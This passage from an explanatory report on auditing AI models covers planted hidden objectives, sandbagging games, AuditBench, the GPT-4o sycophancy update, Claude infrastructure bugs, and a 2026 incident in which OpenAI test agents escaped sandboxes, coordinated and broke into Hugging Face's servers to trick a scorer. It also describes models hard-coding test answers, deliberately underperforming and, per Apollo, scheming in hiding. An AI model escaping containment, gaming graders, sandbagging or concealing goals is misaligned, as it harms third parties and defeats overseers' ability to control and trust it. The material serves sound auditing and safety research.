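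The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder, but Anthropic later found that semantic search with the same query was just as good at finding the documents. The autoencoder had at first seemed to offer a way to extract knowledge that the model did not disclose. The omelette example shows that the two tools are not equivalent, but Anthropic concluded that its work did not settle whether interpretability helps in practical audits.

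### AI agents as auditors

People can play a given auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025), Anthropic presented three AI agents that do this kind of auditing and can start afresh each time.

The first agent played Marks and colleagues' game using conversation, data search and interpretability tools, and solved it in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When another program ran many copies of the agent in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42%. Combining findings also helped spreadsheet inspectors, though they started from a much higher level. Anthropic had used this game while developing the agent, so both figures may be too high.

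The second agent writes tests for a specified behaviour, and in 88% of runs its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. The third holds hundreds of conversations without being told what to look for. It turned up 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to read many suspicious conversations to identify them.

In 2026 Anthropic tried the same game with a newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, which describes a model's activations in ordinary sentences. Agents with this tool did better than those without it and could succeed without the training data, according to the paper in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's interpretability series. Lacking that data, as the fourth team did, may therefore matter less for an auditor who can read activations this way.

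One faulty model is too few to compare tools on, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 for *AuditBench*. They trained each of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, into Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, in four different ways. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

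With ordinary conversation, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Letting it control the raw text as well made no difference, mostly because it used the option badly. The agent never tried plain text continuation in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. The success rate rose to 58.0%, the highest in the comparison, when a helper model wrote a varied set of prompts and returned all the results.

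Interpretability tools did less well. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by three or four percentage points on models trained more thoroughly not to admit the behaviour. They helped in particular cases. With conversation alone, the agent found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs. A sparse autoencoder raised that to 8 runs, but the helper's prompts raised it to 15.

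The agent often had the evidence but did not understand it. One model cheated at impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results. The sparse autoencoder showed features related to the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding. Bishop and McDaid's spreadsheet inspectors likewise missed errors in cells they had looked at.

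Later work trains the model to describe itself. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train a small add-on that makes a model report what it learned in training. An agent with this tool succeeded on 59% of AuditBench runs, against 53% with the next-best tool they compared. They also tested the add-on on a copy of Marks and colleagues' model that other researchers had built from Llama. With the add-on, the model reported 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without it, but never mentioned the objective behind them. In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (November 2026) also used blends of the faulty models to train such an add-on, which raised the share of correct self-descriptions on AuditBench by another 4.7 percentage points.

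### False alarms

A team can find every faulty model by accusing all of them, so a fair game also needs some sound models. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran such a game with partners, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). A red team prepared five models, two of which deliberately underperformed in some tests of ability, which researchers call sandbagging. The other three were sound, though two had harmless oddities such as frequent use of double negatives. A blue team of three or four people had to tell the sandbagging models from the sound ones.

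In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read test transcripts, question the models and examine their activations. It classified only one of the five models correctly, a sandbagger. It judged all three sound models to be sandbaggers with more than 90% confidence, and said it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed" was the other sandbagger. Simple detectors that checked the activations for signs of deception flagged that model, but they also flagged sound ones, and the team didn't trust them.

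In the second phase, the team had another 80 hours and could also train the models. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The team now identified the sandbagging model it had missed and cleared one sound model. But it withdrew its correct verdict on the other sandbagging model, which it had no time to retrain on the relevant test. In the end, it classified two of the five models correctly.

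Sound models sometimes improved with the extra training too, so an improvement didn't prove sandbagging. Removing the fault was easier than detecting it, whereas nobody can correct a faulty spreadsheet formula without first finding it. Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers use this training as a precaution, but warn that sandbagging that arises by itself may be harder to remove than the kind they planted.

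AI auditors also raise false alarms. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tested an auditor on a Llama model with no planted quirk. The auditor correctly reported no quirk only 8% of the time when the model's instructions forbade it to deny having a goal, and about half the time under two other sets of instructions. When it was wrong, it typically reported a vague aim of keeping users engaged, which an auditor could attribute to almost any assistant. AuditBench doesn't penalise false alarms, since it counts nine wrong guesses and one right one as a success.

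Frequent false alarms can make an audit nearly useless. Suppose 10 of 100 models have a hidden fault, and an auditor catches 60% of the faulty ones but also accuses half of the sound ones. The auditor accuses 6 faulty models and 45 sound ones. Only 12% of the accused models are faulty, barely more than the 10% among all the models. Of the 49 that pass, 4 are faulty, or 8%.

Auditors do better when faults are easier to find. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a short version of Anthropic's own audit on three models that sabotaged the company's work and two that didn't. The saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they were doing. An AI agent first produced about 2,100 test conversations. Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to review the results and classified all five models correctly.

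The agent's own summary identified only one of the three sabotaging models. The agent had recorded clear sabotage by the other two, and nearly always flagged it in its notes on individual conversations, but the averages did not make it clear because the sound models also misbehaved occasionally. Bowman found it by reading the highest-scoring conversations. If one conversation can prove sabotage, an auditor should look at the worst results first rather than rely on an average. Bowman did not know the answers beforehand but worked for the developer, so this was not independent validation.

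### Comparison with spreadsheet inspectors

Small prediction models lie between spreadsheets and language models. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, trained eight models to predict stroke patients' outcomes and planted one flaw in each of 24 copies, for example by reversing the effect of a risk factor. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra audited the copies but could only submit invented patients and read the predictions. It found the flaw in 69 of 72 runs and nearly always listed it first. The three runs on each model always agreed, so repeating the audit added nothing.

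But GPT-6 Astra also reported over 1,000 other problems. Of the reports Liu and Yang could check, 60% failed the test they had set in advance. Most of those described something real but small, and 15% of the checkable reports described something that was not in the model. A simple script Liu and Yang wrote for the three kinds of flaw found all 24.

These models have only 25 inputs, so an auditor can map nearly everything they do without looking inside them. GPT-6 Astra wrote formulas that reproduced their outputs almost exactly. Nobody can do that for a language model, because it accepts any text.

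| Test | Who searched | What was planted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine spreadsheet experiments (Panko) | One person | Several errors per sheet | 60% of errors |
| Marks and colleagues' game (Anthropic) | Four teams | One objective | 3 of 4 teams |
| The same game (Anthropic) | AI agents | One objective | 13% of attempts, 42% when pooled |
| Taylor and colleagues | One team | Sandbagging in 2 of 5 models | 1 of 2 in each phase, with 3 and then 2 false alarms |
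| Treutlein and colleagues | One person with an AI agent | Sabotage in 3 of 5 models | 3 of 3, no false alarms |
| Sheshadri and colleagues | AI agent | One behaviour in each of 56 models | 35.5% by conversation, 58.0% with the best tool |
| Liu and Yang | GPT-6 Astra | One flaw in each of 24 small models | 96% of runs |

Several of these rates are close to the 60% for a single spreadsheet inspector, but this is largely a coincidence. The games with human teams are much smaller than the spreadsheet experiments. If three of four teams succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%.

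The rates also measure different things. A spreadsheet inspector who finds five of eight errors scores 63%, whereas an auditor with one fault to find either succeeds or fails. These games don't show whether an auditor who found one fault would go on to find a second. The add-on that brought out 16 behaviours but missed their common cause would count as a partial success under the spreadsheet scoring and a failure under the auditing scoring. Marks and colleagues' teams also knew that the model was faulty and received one of its behaviours as a clue.

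The results also depend on who hid the faults and who looked for them. People who build spreadsheets rarely try to defeat the inspector, but the British red team did, so its game may be better evidence about dishonest developers than about ordinary accidents. AuditBench's investigator was a lightweight model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better.

The largest uncertainty is whether the results apply to faults that nobody planted. Aurigemma and Panko tested this for spreadsheets and found that auditing software did far worse on accidental errors than on planted ones. AI auditing tools could show a similar drop. Sheshadri and colleagues note that narrow training on one behaviour changes a small, recognisable part of the model, which may make the fault easier to find than one that emerged gradually. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) likewise says it is unclear whether a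 tool that helps with implanted behaviours also helps with natural ones.

### How much access an audit needs

The title of *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) states one side of the argument. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and see outputs. An auditor with the weights can also use interpretability tools, train the model further, and search much more efficiently for inputs that make it fail. The British game supports this view, because the blue team caught one of the sandbaggers only after the team could train the models. The fourth team's failure in Marks and colleagues' game also supports it.

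AuditBench seems to contradict this, since its best tools did not use the model's internals. But those tools need control over the raw text that the model continues, which an ordinary chat window doesn't offer. Using only what a chat window offers, the agent found about a third of the faults. An access rule that distinguishes only between "black-box" and "white-box" would not account for this difference, which was larger than any gain from the interpretability tools.

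*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum. The results of black-box tests reflect how the system behaves in practice, the same tests work on any model, and black-box access carries fewer risks than deeper access.

Goyal and colleagues measured how much access to a model helps in three kinds of audit. The first was estimating how differently a model treats two groups of people. Asking the model more questions helped a good deal, but seeing inside it hardly helped, because the difference depends only on the model's outputs. A checker can likewise estimate the error rate of the hospital's dose assistant without seeing its weights.

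The second was to detect whether a developer had reported the model's real answer to a question or its answer to a different one. An auditor that saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many questions it asked. Access to all the model's layers raised the average AUC from 0.50 to about 0.69.

The third was recognising lies told by language models. With 3,000 sample answers and no access to the model's internals, the average AUC was 0.90. With the activations of one layer, it was 0.92 using only 100 samples and 0.98 using 3,000. Deeper layers added little. Even with full access, the average fell from 0.99 to 0.67 on kinds of lie that were not in the detector's training data. This matters for audits because a developer can't supply examples of a fault that nobody has discovered, even if it opens up its model to the auditor.

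Developers object that giving others access to weights and training data is risky. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards or train the safeguards away. Training data may contain personal information, and both the data and the weights can reveal trade secrets. Goyal and colleagues point out that even black-box access lets people extract training data or train a cheaper imitation of the model, so refusing deeper access doesn't remove the risk.

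The objection applies most strongly to giving auditors copies. The teams in Marks and colleagues' game needed to search the data and run tools on the model, and an auditor could do both on the developer's computers without taking copies. Embedded evaluators work roughly this way, and METR, an independent evaluator, has examined internal data at Anthropic. Working this way may make evaluators less independent. Goyal and colleagues contrast a small number of embedded evaluators with a much larger number of outside auditors, who have less access but are also less dependent on the developer's goodwill.

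## Two faults of 2025 that appeared after release

Even an auditor with full access can examine only the version of a system that exists during the audit, and developers change their systems often. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic both released changes that passed the companies' own tests but made their assistants worse. No independent validator took part in either case. OpenAI's fault was statistical, a tendency to flatter users, and the company noticed it within days. Anthropic had three formula faults in the software that runs its models, and the first lasted a month.

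### The update that flattered users

In April 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains that engineers update such a model by testing many small changes to the training separately, then combining them and testing the result. The April update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes that the combined changes weakened its main reward, which had kept flattery in check. The new model was sycophantic, putting users' approval ahead of good answers. It praised people excessively and endorsed their doubts, anger and impulsive plans.

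The update had gone through four kinds of check:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated test sets | Maths, coding, chat, personality, usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mainly harm that a malicious user could do | Nothing that stopped the release |
| Trial with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between answers, usage | Users liked it |
| Expert testers | How the model felt in conversation | Some found it slightly off |

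None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had researchers working on related problems. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, had an entire section against sycophancy.

The trial with users could not fill this gap because it measured whether people liked the answers, and the new reward had trained the model to give answers people liked. A larger trial would only have shown more precisely that people liked them.

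OpenAI then had to choose between following the good test results and following the testers' impression. It released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI wrote that its testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Three of them said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Four said users in the trial were more likely to come back daily, a figure that mattered to the product team. If these employees are right, the testers had found the fault but, like JPMorgan's model reviewers, had too little influence.

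The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see from early usage and complaints that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

The earlier version, from late March, also flattered users. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI did not go back further because it wanted to keep the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. Restoring an old version is a quick repair, but somebody still has to test it for the fault. Adler's *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* raised this issue in May.

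Signs had appeared in March, when Altman and other OpenAI leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The company was searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that The New York Times found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. The April update was in use for only about five days, so it can't account for most of these cases.

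OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behaviour problems block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' judgement. It also planned an extra trial phase for volunteers before some releases, and said it would announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the change to be small.

### Three bugs in the software that runs Claude

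Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip and offers it directly and through Amazon's and Google's cloud services. *A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, explains how three bugs in this infrastructure overlapped.

The first fault began on 5 August, when 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model started going to servers set up for an upcoming version that would accept much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests among its servers increased the number of misdirected requests, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first one, so some users got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted.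 Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, though the correction took longer to reach all platforms.

The second bug was a wrong setting that Anthropic applied to servers with Google's chips on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to fragments of text that should have been very unlikely. An answer to a question in English might contain a Thai word, and code might contain obvious syntax errors. The bug affected two Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September, when Anthropic undid the change.

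The third was in the step that chooses the next fragment. The software picked out the most likely candidates with a fast approximate method. In December 2024 Anthropic had found that the most likely fragment sometimes vanished from the list because steps of the calculation rounded numbers differently, and had added a workaround. In late August 2025 engineers rewrote this code and, believing they had removed the cause, took out the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. With some models, and when the chip processed certain numbers of requests together, the approximate method returned completely wrong candidates, so the same question could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic undid the change for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September, and later switched to an exact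 method.

An engineer who knew where to look could identify the routing rule, the setting and the code responsible, but from outside, the effects of all three looked like random variation. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, Sonnet 4 normally gets 80% right, and the wrong server spoils half of the answers that would have been right. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the score falls by about 0.3 points, less than it commonly varies by chance. With 16% misrouted, it falls by 6.4 points, and anyone running the test at that hour would probably notice.

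Anthropic gave similar reasons for missing the bugs. Its evaluations were too noisy, and Claude often recovers from a single mistake, so the final answer may still be right. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Each bug also had different symptoms on different platforms.

Users had been complaining since early August, but their reports were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints. Anthropic opened an investigation only in late August, when complaints grew more frequent and persistent, and didn't immediately connect the sharp rise in complaints on 29 August with that day's routing change. It added Opus 3 to the affected models in its public incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), only on 12 September. Afterwards Anthropic developed tests that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and promised to run quality tests continuously on the systems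 that serve users.

### Similar faults in 2026

The following spring, users again complained about Claude for weeks before Anthropic could explain the cause. Nolan (2026) reported the complaints on 14 April in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*. Nine days later, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced them to three changes, none of them to the models.

The first fault came from a deliberate trade-off. On 4 March Anthropic shortened Claude Code's default reasoning to reduce long waits, and on 7 April it reversed the change because users preferred better answers. The second was a coding error. When a user returned after more than an hour, the software was meant to delete Claude's older reasoning once, but from 26 March it did so on every later turn, so Claude kept losing the record of why it had done things. The change had passed multiple human and automated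 code reviews, several kinds of test and use by Anthropic's own staff. Two unrelated experiments helped hide the bug inside the company, and engineers took over a week to find it.

The third change is harder to classify. On 16 April Anthropic added an instruction telling Claude to keep most final answers under 100 words and the text between its actions under 25 words. Weeks of testing had shown no loss of quality. Engineers then ran a broader set of tests while removing instructions line by line, found that this one lowered a score by 3%, and withdrew it on 20 April. The fault was in a specific line that anyone could read, but nobody could tell from reading it how much it would harm Claude's work.

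Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to these instructions and releases risky changes gradually. It also tried its AI reviewer on the faulty code. Claude Opus 4.7 found the deletion bug when it could see all the related code, but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging, but the trial used code known to be faulty, so it doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise.

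A less harmful fault at OpenAI had a cause much like that of the flattery. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175% more often after the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025. People noticed the habit by reading answers, not from a falling test score. Two-thirds of the goblins were in answers to users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, which produced only 2.5% of all answers. On average, a Nerdy answer contained nearly 80 times as many goblins as any other. One reward in training had favoured metaphors with such creatures, and the habit had spread to answers without that personality. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so it had the habit too.

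### When to check again

A validation covers one model in one configuration, judged by one set of tests. OpenAI changed its model in a way its tests didn't cover. In August 2025, Anthropic changed the software around its models but not the models themselves, so an audit of Sonnet 4's weights would have found nothing wrong.

A company can repeat a validation on a fixed date, after a change, or when monitoring suggests a problem. For a check every three months, the chance that it falls while a fault is present depends on how long the fault lasts:

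| Fault | Days in use | Chance that a quarterly check falls in that time | Check on the change that would probably have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | 5 | 5% | Test for sycophancy |
| Claude's misrouted requests | 30 | 33% | Count of requests reaching each kind of server |
| Claude's corrupted output | 8 | 9% | Search for characters from the wrong alphabet |
| Claude's wrong candidates | 18 | 20% | Comparison with the exact method for many batch sizes |
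| Claude Code's lost reasoning | 15 | 16% | Several turns of work after an idle hour |
| Claude Code's length limits | 4 | 4% | The broader tests that Anthropic ran later |

Even a check on the right day might miss the fault. Checks on fixed dates are more useful for slow changes such as the goblins, which increased over months though no single update looked alarming.

Every fault in the table followed a change, so the energy company's rule requiring independent review of each functional change seems better. But both companies did test their changes, and mostly lacked the right test. They also have to decide what counts as a change, and few people would have thought that spreading requests differently among servers called for a new check of Claude's answers.

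Laws and codes often refer only to "material" or "substantial" changes, so Abraham and Bucknall (2026) propose more precise rules in *Silent Updates*. A developer would have to repeat the full evaluation when a model's abilities or refusals shift beyond a set threshold, and update its documents when behaviour drifts. It would also have to record changes to instructions, filters or routing in a public log. Such an entry might have helped users and engineers connect the complaints with their cause, though it would not have prevented the August misrouting.

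User complaints led to the discovery of all six faults, either directly or by prompting investigations. They exposed the flattery, which was common and easy to recognise, within days, but took a month to expose the misrouting.

### Monitoring a system in use

OpenAI now tries to predict a model's failure rates before release and checks the predictions afterwards. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers take real ChatGPT conversations, remove identifying details, and have the new model write the next answer. Another model grades the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations the same way.

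When a misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the method predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. For disallowed content it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual test of difficult prompts. But for GPT-5.4 its estimates were no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. It predicted that one misbehaviour, "calculator hacking", would occur 1.7 times per 100,000 answers, but it occurred 35.2 times. Williams and colleagues attribute this error mainly to differences between the simulation and the real ChatGPT environment.

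The method would probably have exposed GPT-4o's flattery, which appeared in ordinary conversations, if somebody had written a grader for it. Its automated search for new kinds of misbehaviour might have found the flattery even without a grader. The method could not have found bugs that existed only on the servers answering real users.

To detect later changes, a developer can keep a sample of a model's answers and measure how much new answers differ from it. *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management* (2026) suggests comparing new answers with either the previous sample or the original one. Comparing only with the previous sample can miss gradual change. If a word becomes 10% more common every month, each monthly comparison shows only a small difference, but after a year the model uses the word about three times as often.

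Outsiders can do some of this monitoring cheaply. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" every hour to 189 online services that run language models, and recorded the probabilities of the first fragment of the answer. This costs about $0.14 a year per service. In just over four months they found 37 suspected changes. Two of the providers they asked refused to give details, and two did not reply. The method can show that a service changed, but not what changed or whether the answers got worse. It would probably have missed the early misrouting of Claude, because it compares sets of 24 answers, and with 0.8% of requests misrouted, most sets would contain no misrouted answer. Only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reveal the necessary probabilities. *Token-Efficient Change Detection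 in LLM APIs* (2026) presents a method that works without them and reports a trial on 131 services.

Customers can also rerun their own tests, though a single failure is hard to interpret. In *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), a database function written with Sonnet 4 passed every test one day and failed one the next. The paper suggests that an unannounced change may be responsible, but the random choice of text fragments could also have caused the failure.

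Outsiders also struggle to connect what they measure with what the developer tested. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine developers and found that none let outsiders confirm that the model being served was the one in the developer's safety report. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten releases in nineteen months. Six of the nine also had terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could discourage it.

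### What a validator could have added

A validator at OpenAI could have checked which test covered each rule in the Model Spec. That would have made it obvious that there was no test for sycophancy. Such a test was feasible, since Anthropic had developed one in 2022. The validator would also have needed the authority to delay the release, and could have tested the March version before OpenAI restored it.

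For Claude, an outsider could have asked the same questions through Anthropic's service and through Amazon's. The second and third bugs did not affect Amazon's service, and misrouting there never exceeded 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests. A lasting difference between the two services' answers would have pointed to the software rather than the model. On the assumptions used above, detecting the misrouting would have taken about 700 questions on each service in the worst hour, but about 250,000 in early August. To find the corrupted output, a program could have searched the answers for Thai characters.

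A reviewer inside Anthropic could have asked for evidence that the December workaround was no longer needed. However, several reviewers missed the 2026 deletion bug when they read the code, and developers make so many changes that an outside validator could hardly review them all. Testing the company's monitoring may be more useful. With the company's agreement, the validator could plant a known fault in 1% of the requests from the company's own staff and measure how long the company takes to notice.

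## The Hugging Face breach of July 2026 and the meaning of first use

The faults of 2025 caused harm after release. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was still testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. Most of the damage came from a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule requiring validation before release would not have applied to it.

### What happened

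Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. On 16 July, the company announced in *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that a system of AI agents had broken into part of its infrastructure and reached some internal datasets and several credentials. It found no sign that the agents had altered the public models or datasets, and it did not know whose agents they were. Five days later, OpenAI said the agents were its own. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the episode "a significant security incident during evaluation of our models", as Fatimah reported in *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (2026).

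The evaluation was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measures how well models can exploit software flaws. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to find out the most they could do. Barnett and Thiergart mention access to a model without safety training as one of the few advantages that testers can have over attackers, but using such a model also makes the test more dangerous. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, a closed-off virtual computer without internet access. The agents got around these controls, exchanged messages, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's servers.

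OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this partly to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of the company's models, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. The agents rarely gave up, and many looked for a way to cheat.

Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. METR and Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's first statement, published on 21 July, had explained the attack as an attempt to get the test's answers (OpenAI, 2026). The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic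 scorer worked so they could trick it. Many already had the right answer but expected the scorer to reject it because they had not found it in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were found, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

The investigators took no payment and read more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say that it removed nothing important beyond what they noted. They studied mainly the week from 7 to 13 July. The earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response were outside their remit, so for the two months before the breach the public has only OpenAI's account:

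| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a message for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission |
| Late May | An OpenAI team notices both kinds of behaviour |
| 5 July | After an outage, security staff open an incident and begin repairs |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start exchanging messages again |
| 11 July | Agents run commands on Hugging Face's servers |
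| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | An OpenAI security alert leads to an investigation |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models were responsible |

The managers who handled the 5 July incident did not know how significant the agents' messages were. They treated the incident as an ordinary security problem, and the tests resumed after staff made the repairs.

### When does an AI model's first use begin?

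A checker can copy a spreadsheet, enter absurd numbers and delete the copy. The test affects nothing else, because a spreadsheet normally only calculates. Its first use comes when somebody relies on a result. The energy company had not checked its 900 most critical files before their first use, but it could still check them later without adding to the risk.

Some AI systems allow the same separation because they produce a number or text that has no effect until a person acts on it. Mass General Brigham ran its sepsis model for months without showing doctors the scores. A pharmacist can check the hospital's dose assistant without any patient receiving the dose.

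An agent is different because testing its abilities requires letting it act. To find out whether a model can break into a computer, testers have to give it a computer to break into, and the test is harmless only if the sandbox contains it. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox, but the agents escaped by combining previously unknown flaws in software that the sandbox relied on. The validation had missed these formula faults, which programmers could correct once they knew of them.

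Agents also act before there is a finished model to test. In reinforcement learning, which rewards high-scoring behaviour, a model attempts many tasks that require tools and a sandbox. The first unauthorised messages and internet access in OpenAI's timeline date from this stage, about six to eight weeks before the agents entered Hugging Face.

The version of an AI system under test can be more dangerous than the one on sale, a difference that doesn't arise between two copies of the same spreadsheet. OpenAI measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym. Using the instructions and surrounding software of ordinary ChatGPT could reduce that rate by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI devised this measurement after the breach, and it covers only one set of tasks. Still, a validator who examined only the product would have seen a much safer system than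 the one that attacked Hugging Face.

Anthropic said that a Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The day before OpenAI took responsibility for the breach, it described pausing another model that had left its sandbox and posted to GitHub, a code-sharing site (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*).

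It therefore makes sense to count an agent's first use as the first time it runs with tools that could affect the outside world if the sandbox failed. Nobody can fully validate the model at that point, because training will go on changing it, but an independent reviewer could check the sandbox, the monitoring and the rules for stopping a run. At OpenAI, such a check would have found that the company's software for checking models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour was not running on these tests. OpenAI says the version it had by August would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That version may have benefited from hindsight, since OpenAI had been using what it learned from the breach to improve its monitoring.

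OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the breach, uses tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. After the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. These rules are sensible, but OpenAI itself decides whether it has followed them.

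### Checking a model during training

Outside evaluators who test a model before release usually see the final checkpoint, the version saved at the end of training, or one close to it. In *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued that this is not enough. The paper was published on 5 July, six days before the agents reached Hugging Face's servers. It focuses mainly on scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them.

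Apollo reasons that a scheming model escapes detection at the final checkpoint only if it avoids obvious misbehaviour for as long as its developers can effectively oversee it, and nobody understands its reasoning well enough to guess how it would act in other circumstances. A model might come to meet both conditions gradually. Halfway through training, it might write openly about pretending to share its developers' aims, and later training might remove the writing without removing the goal. An assessor who tested only the final version might then miss scheming that a test halfway through could have caught. Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is easier to detect during training, and concedes that it might never be visible.

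The proposal has three parts, which need increasingly different kinds of access:

- In checkpoint evaluations, assessors test versions of the model saved during training. They can question these versions directly or send the developer a fixed set of tests to run.
- In data inspections, they examine the material the model learned from, including example answers, practice tasks, the rules for grading them and the model's own attempts.
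- In process reviews, the developer gives them a record of what it noticed during training and what it changed in response.

Apollo's reason for the process reviews is that a series of reasonable repairs can hide a fault. Suppose developers see alarming statements in a model's reasoning and add examples of better reasoning to its training. If they do this often enough, the model may stop writing such statements but still act on them. Nobody could tell from the final version how many times they had done this.

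The agents wrote plainly about what they were doing, and some noted that it was probably unauthorised. Anyone reading their reasoning at the time could have seen this, so the breach is not an example of the scheming Apollo describes. It supports a simpler argument for earlier checks, that a model can do harm before its final checkpoint exists or, as with the prototype, even if nobody plans to release it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo, wrote on X that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

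An outside assessor might well have found warning signs in the training records. OpenAI's later review showed that, during a training run that contributed to the prototype, agents sent each other unauthorised messages and tried to probe the systems around them more and more often. But a team inside OpenAI had already noticed such behaviour in late May, and the company didn't act on it in time. It could also have failed to act on an outsider's warning, as JPMorgan did with the condition set by its model reviewers. Apollo's proposal goes into much more detail about what assessors should see than about who must act on their findings.

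### Costs of earlier checks and the case for release

Developers have good reason to hesitate, because the details of how they train a model are among their most valuable secrets. Apollo treats training data and training techniques as separate risks. Training data is worth stealing mainly in bulk, so a developer can have assessors work on the developer's own computers and limit how much data they can copy out. A new training technique may fit into a few sentences, which an assessor can't forget after reading. Apollo relies on confidentiality agreements to protect such techniques, and it suggests practising first on old training runs or small portions of data.

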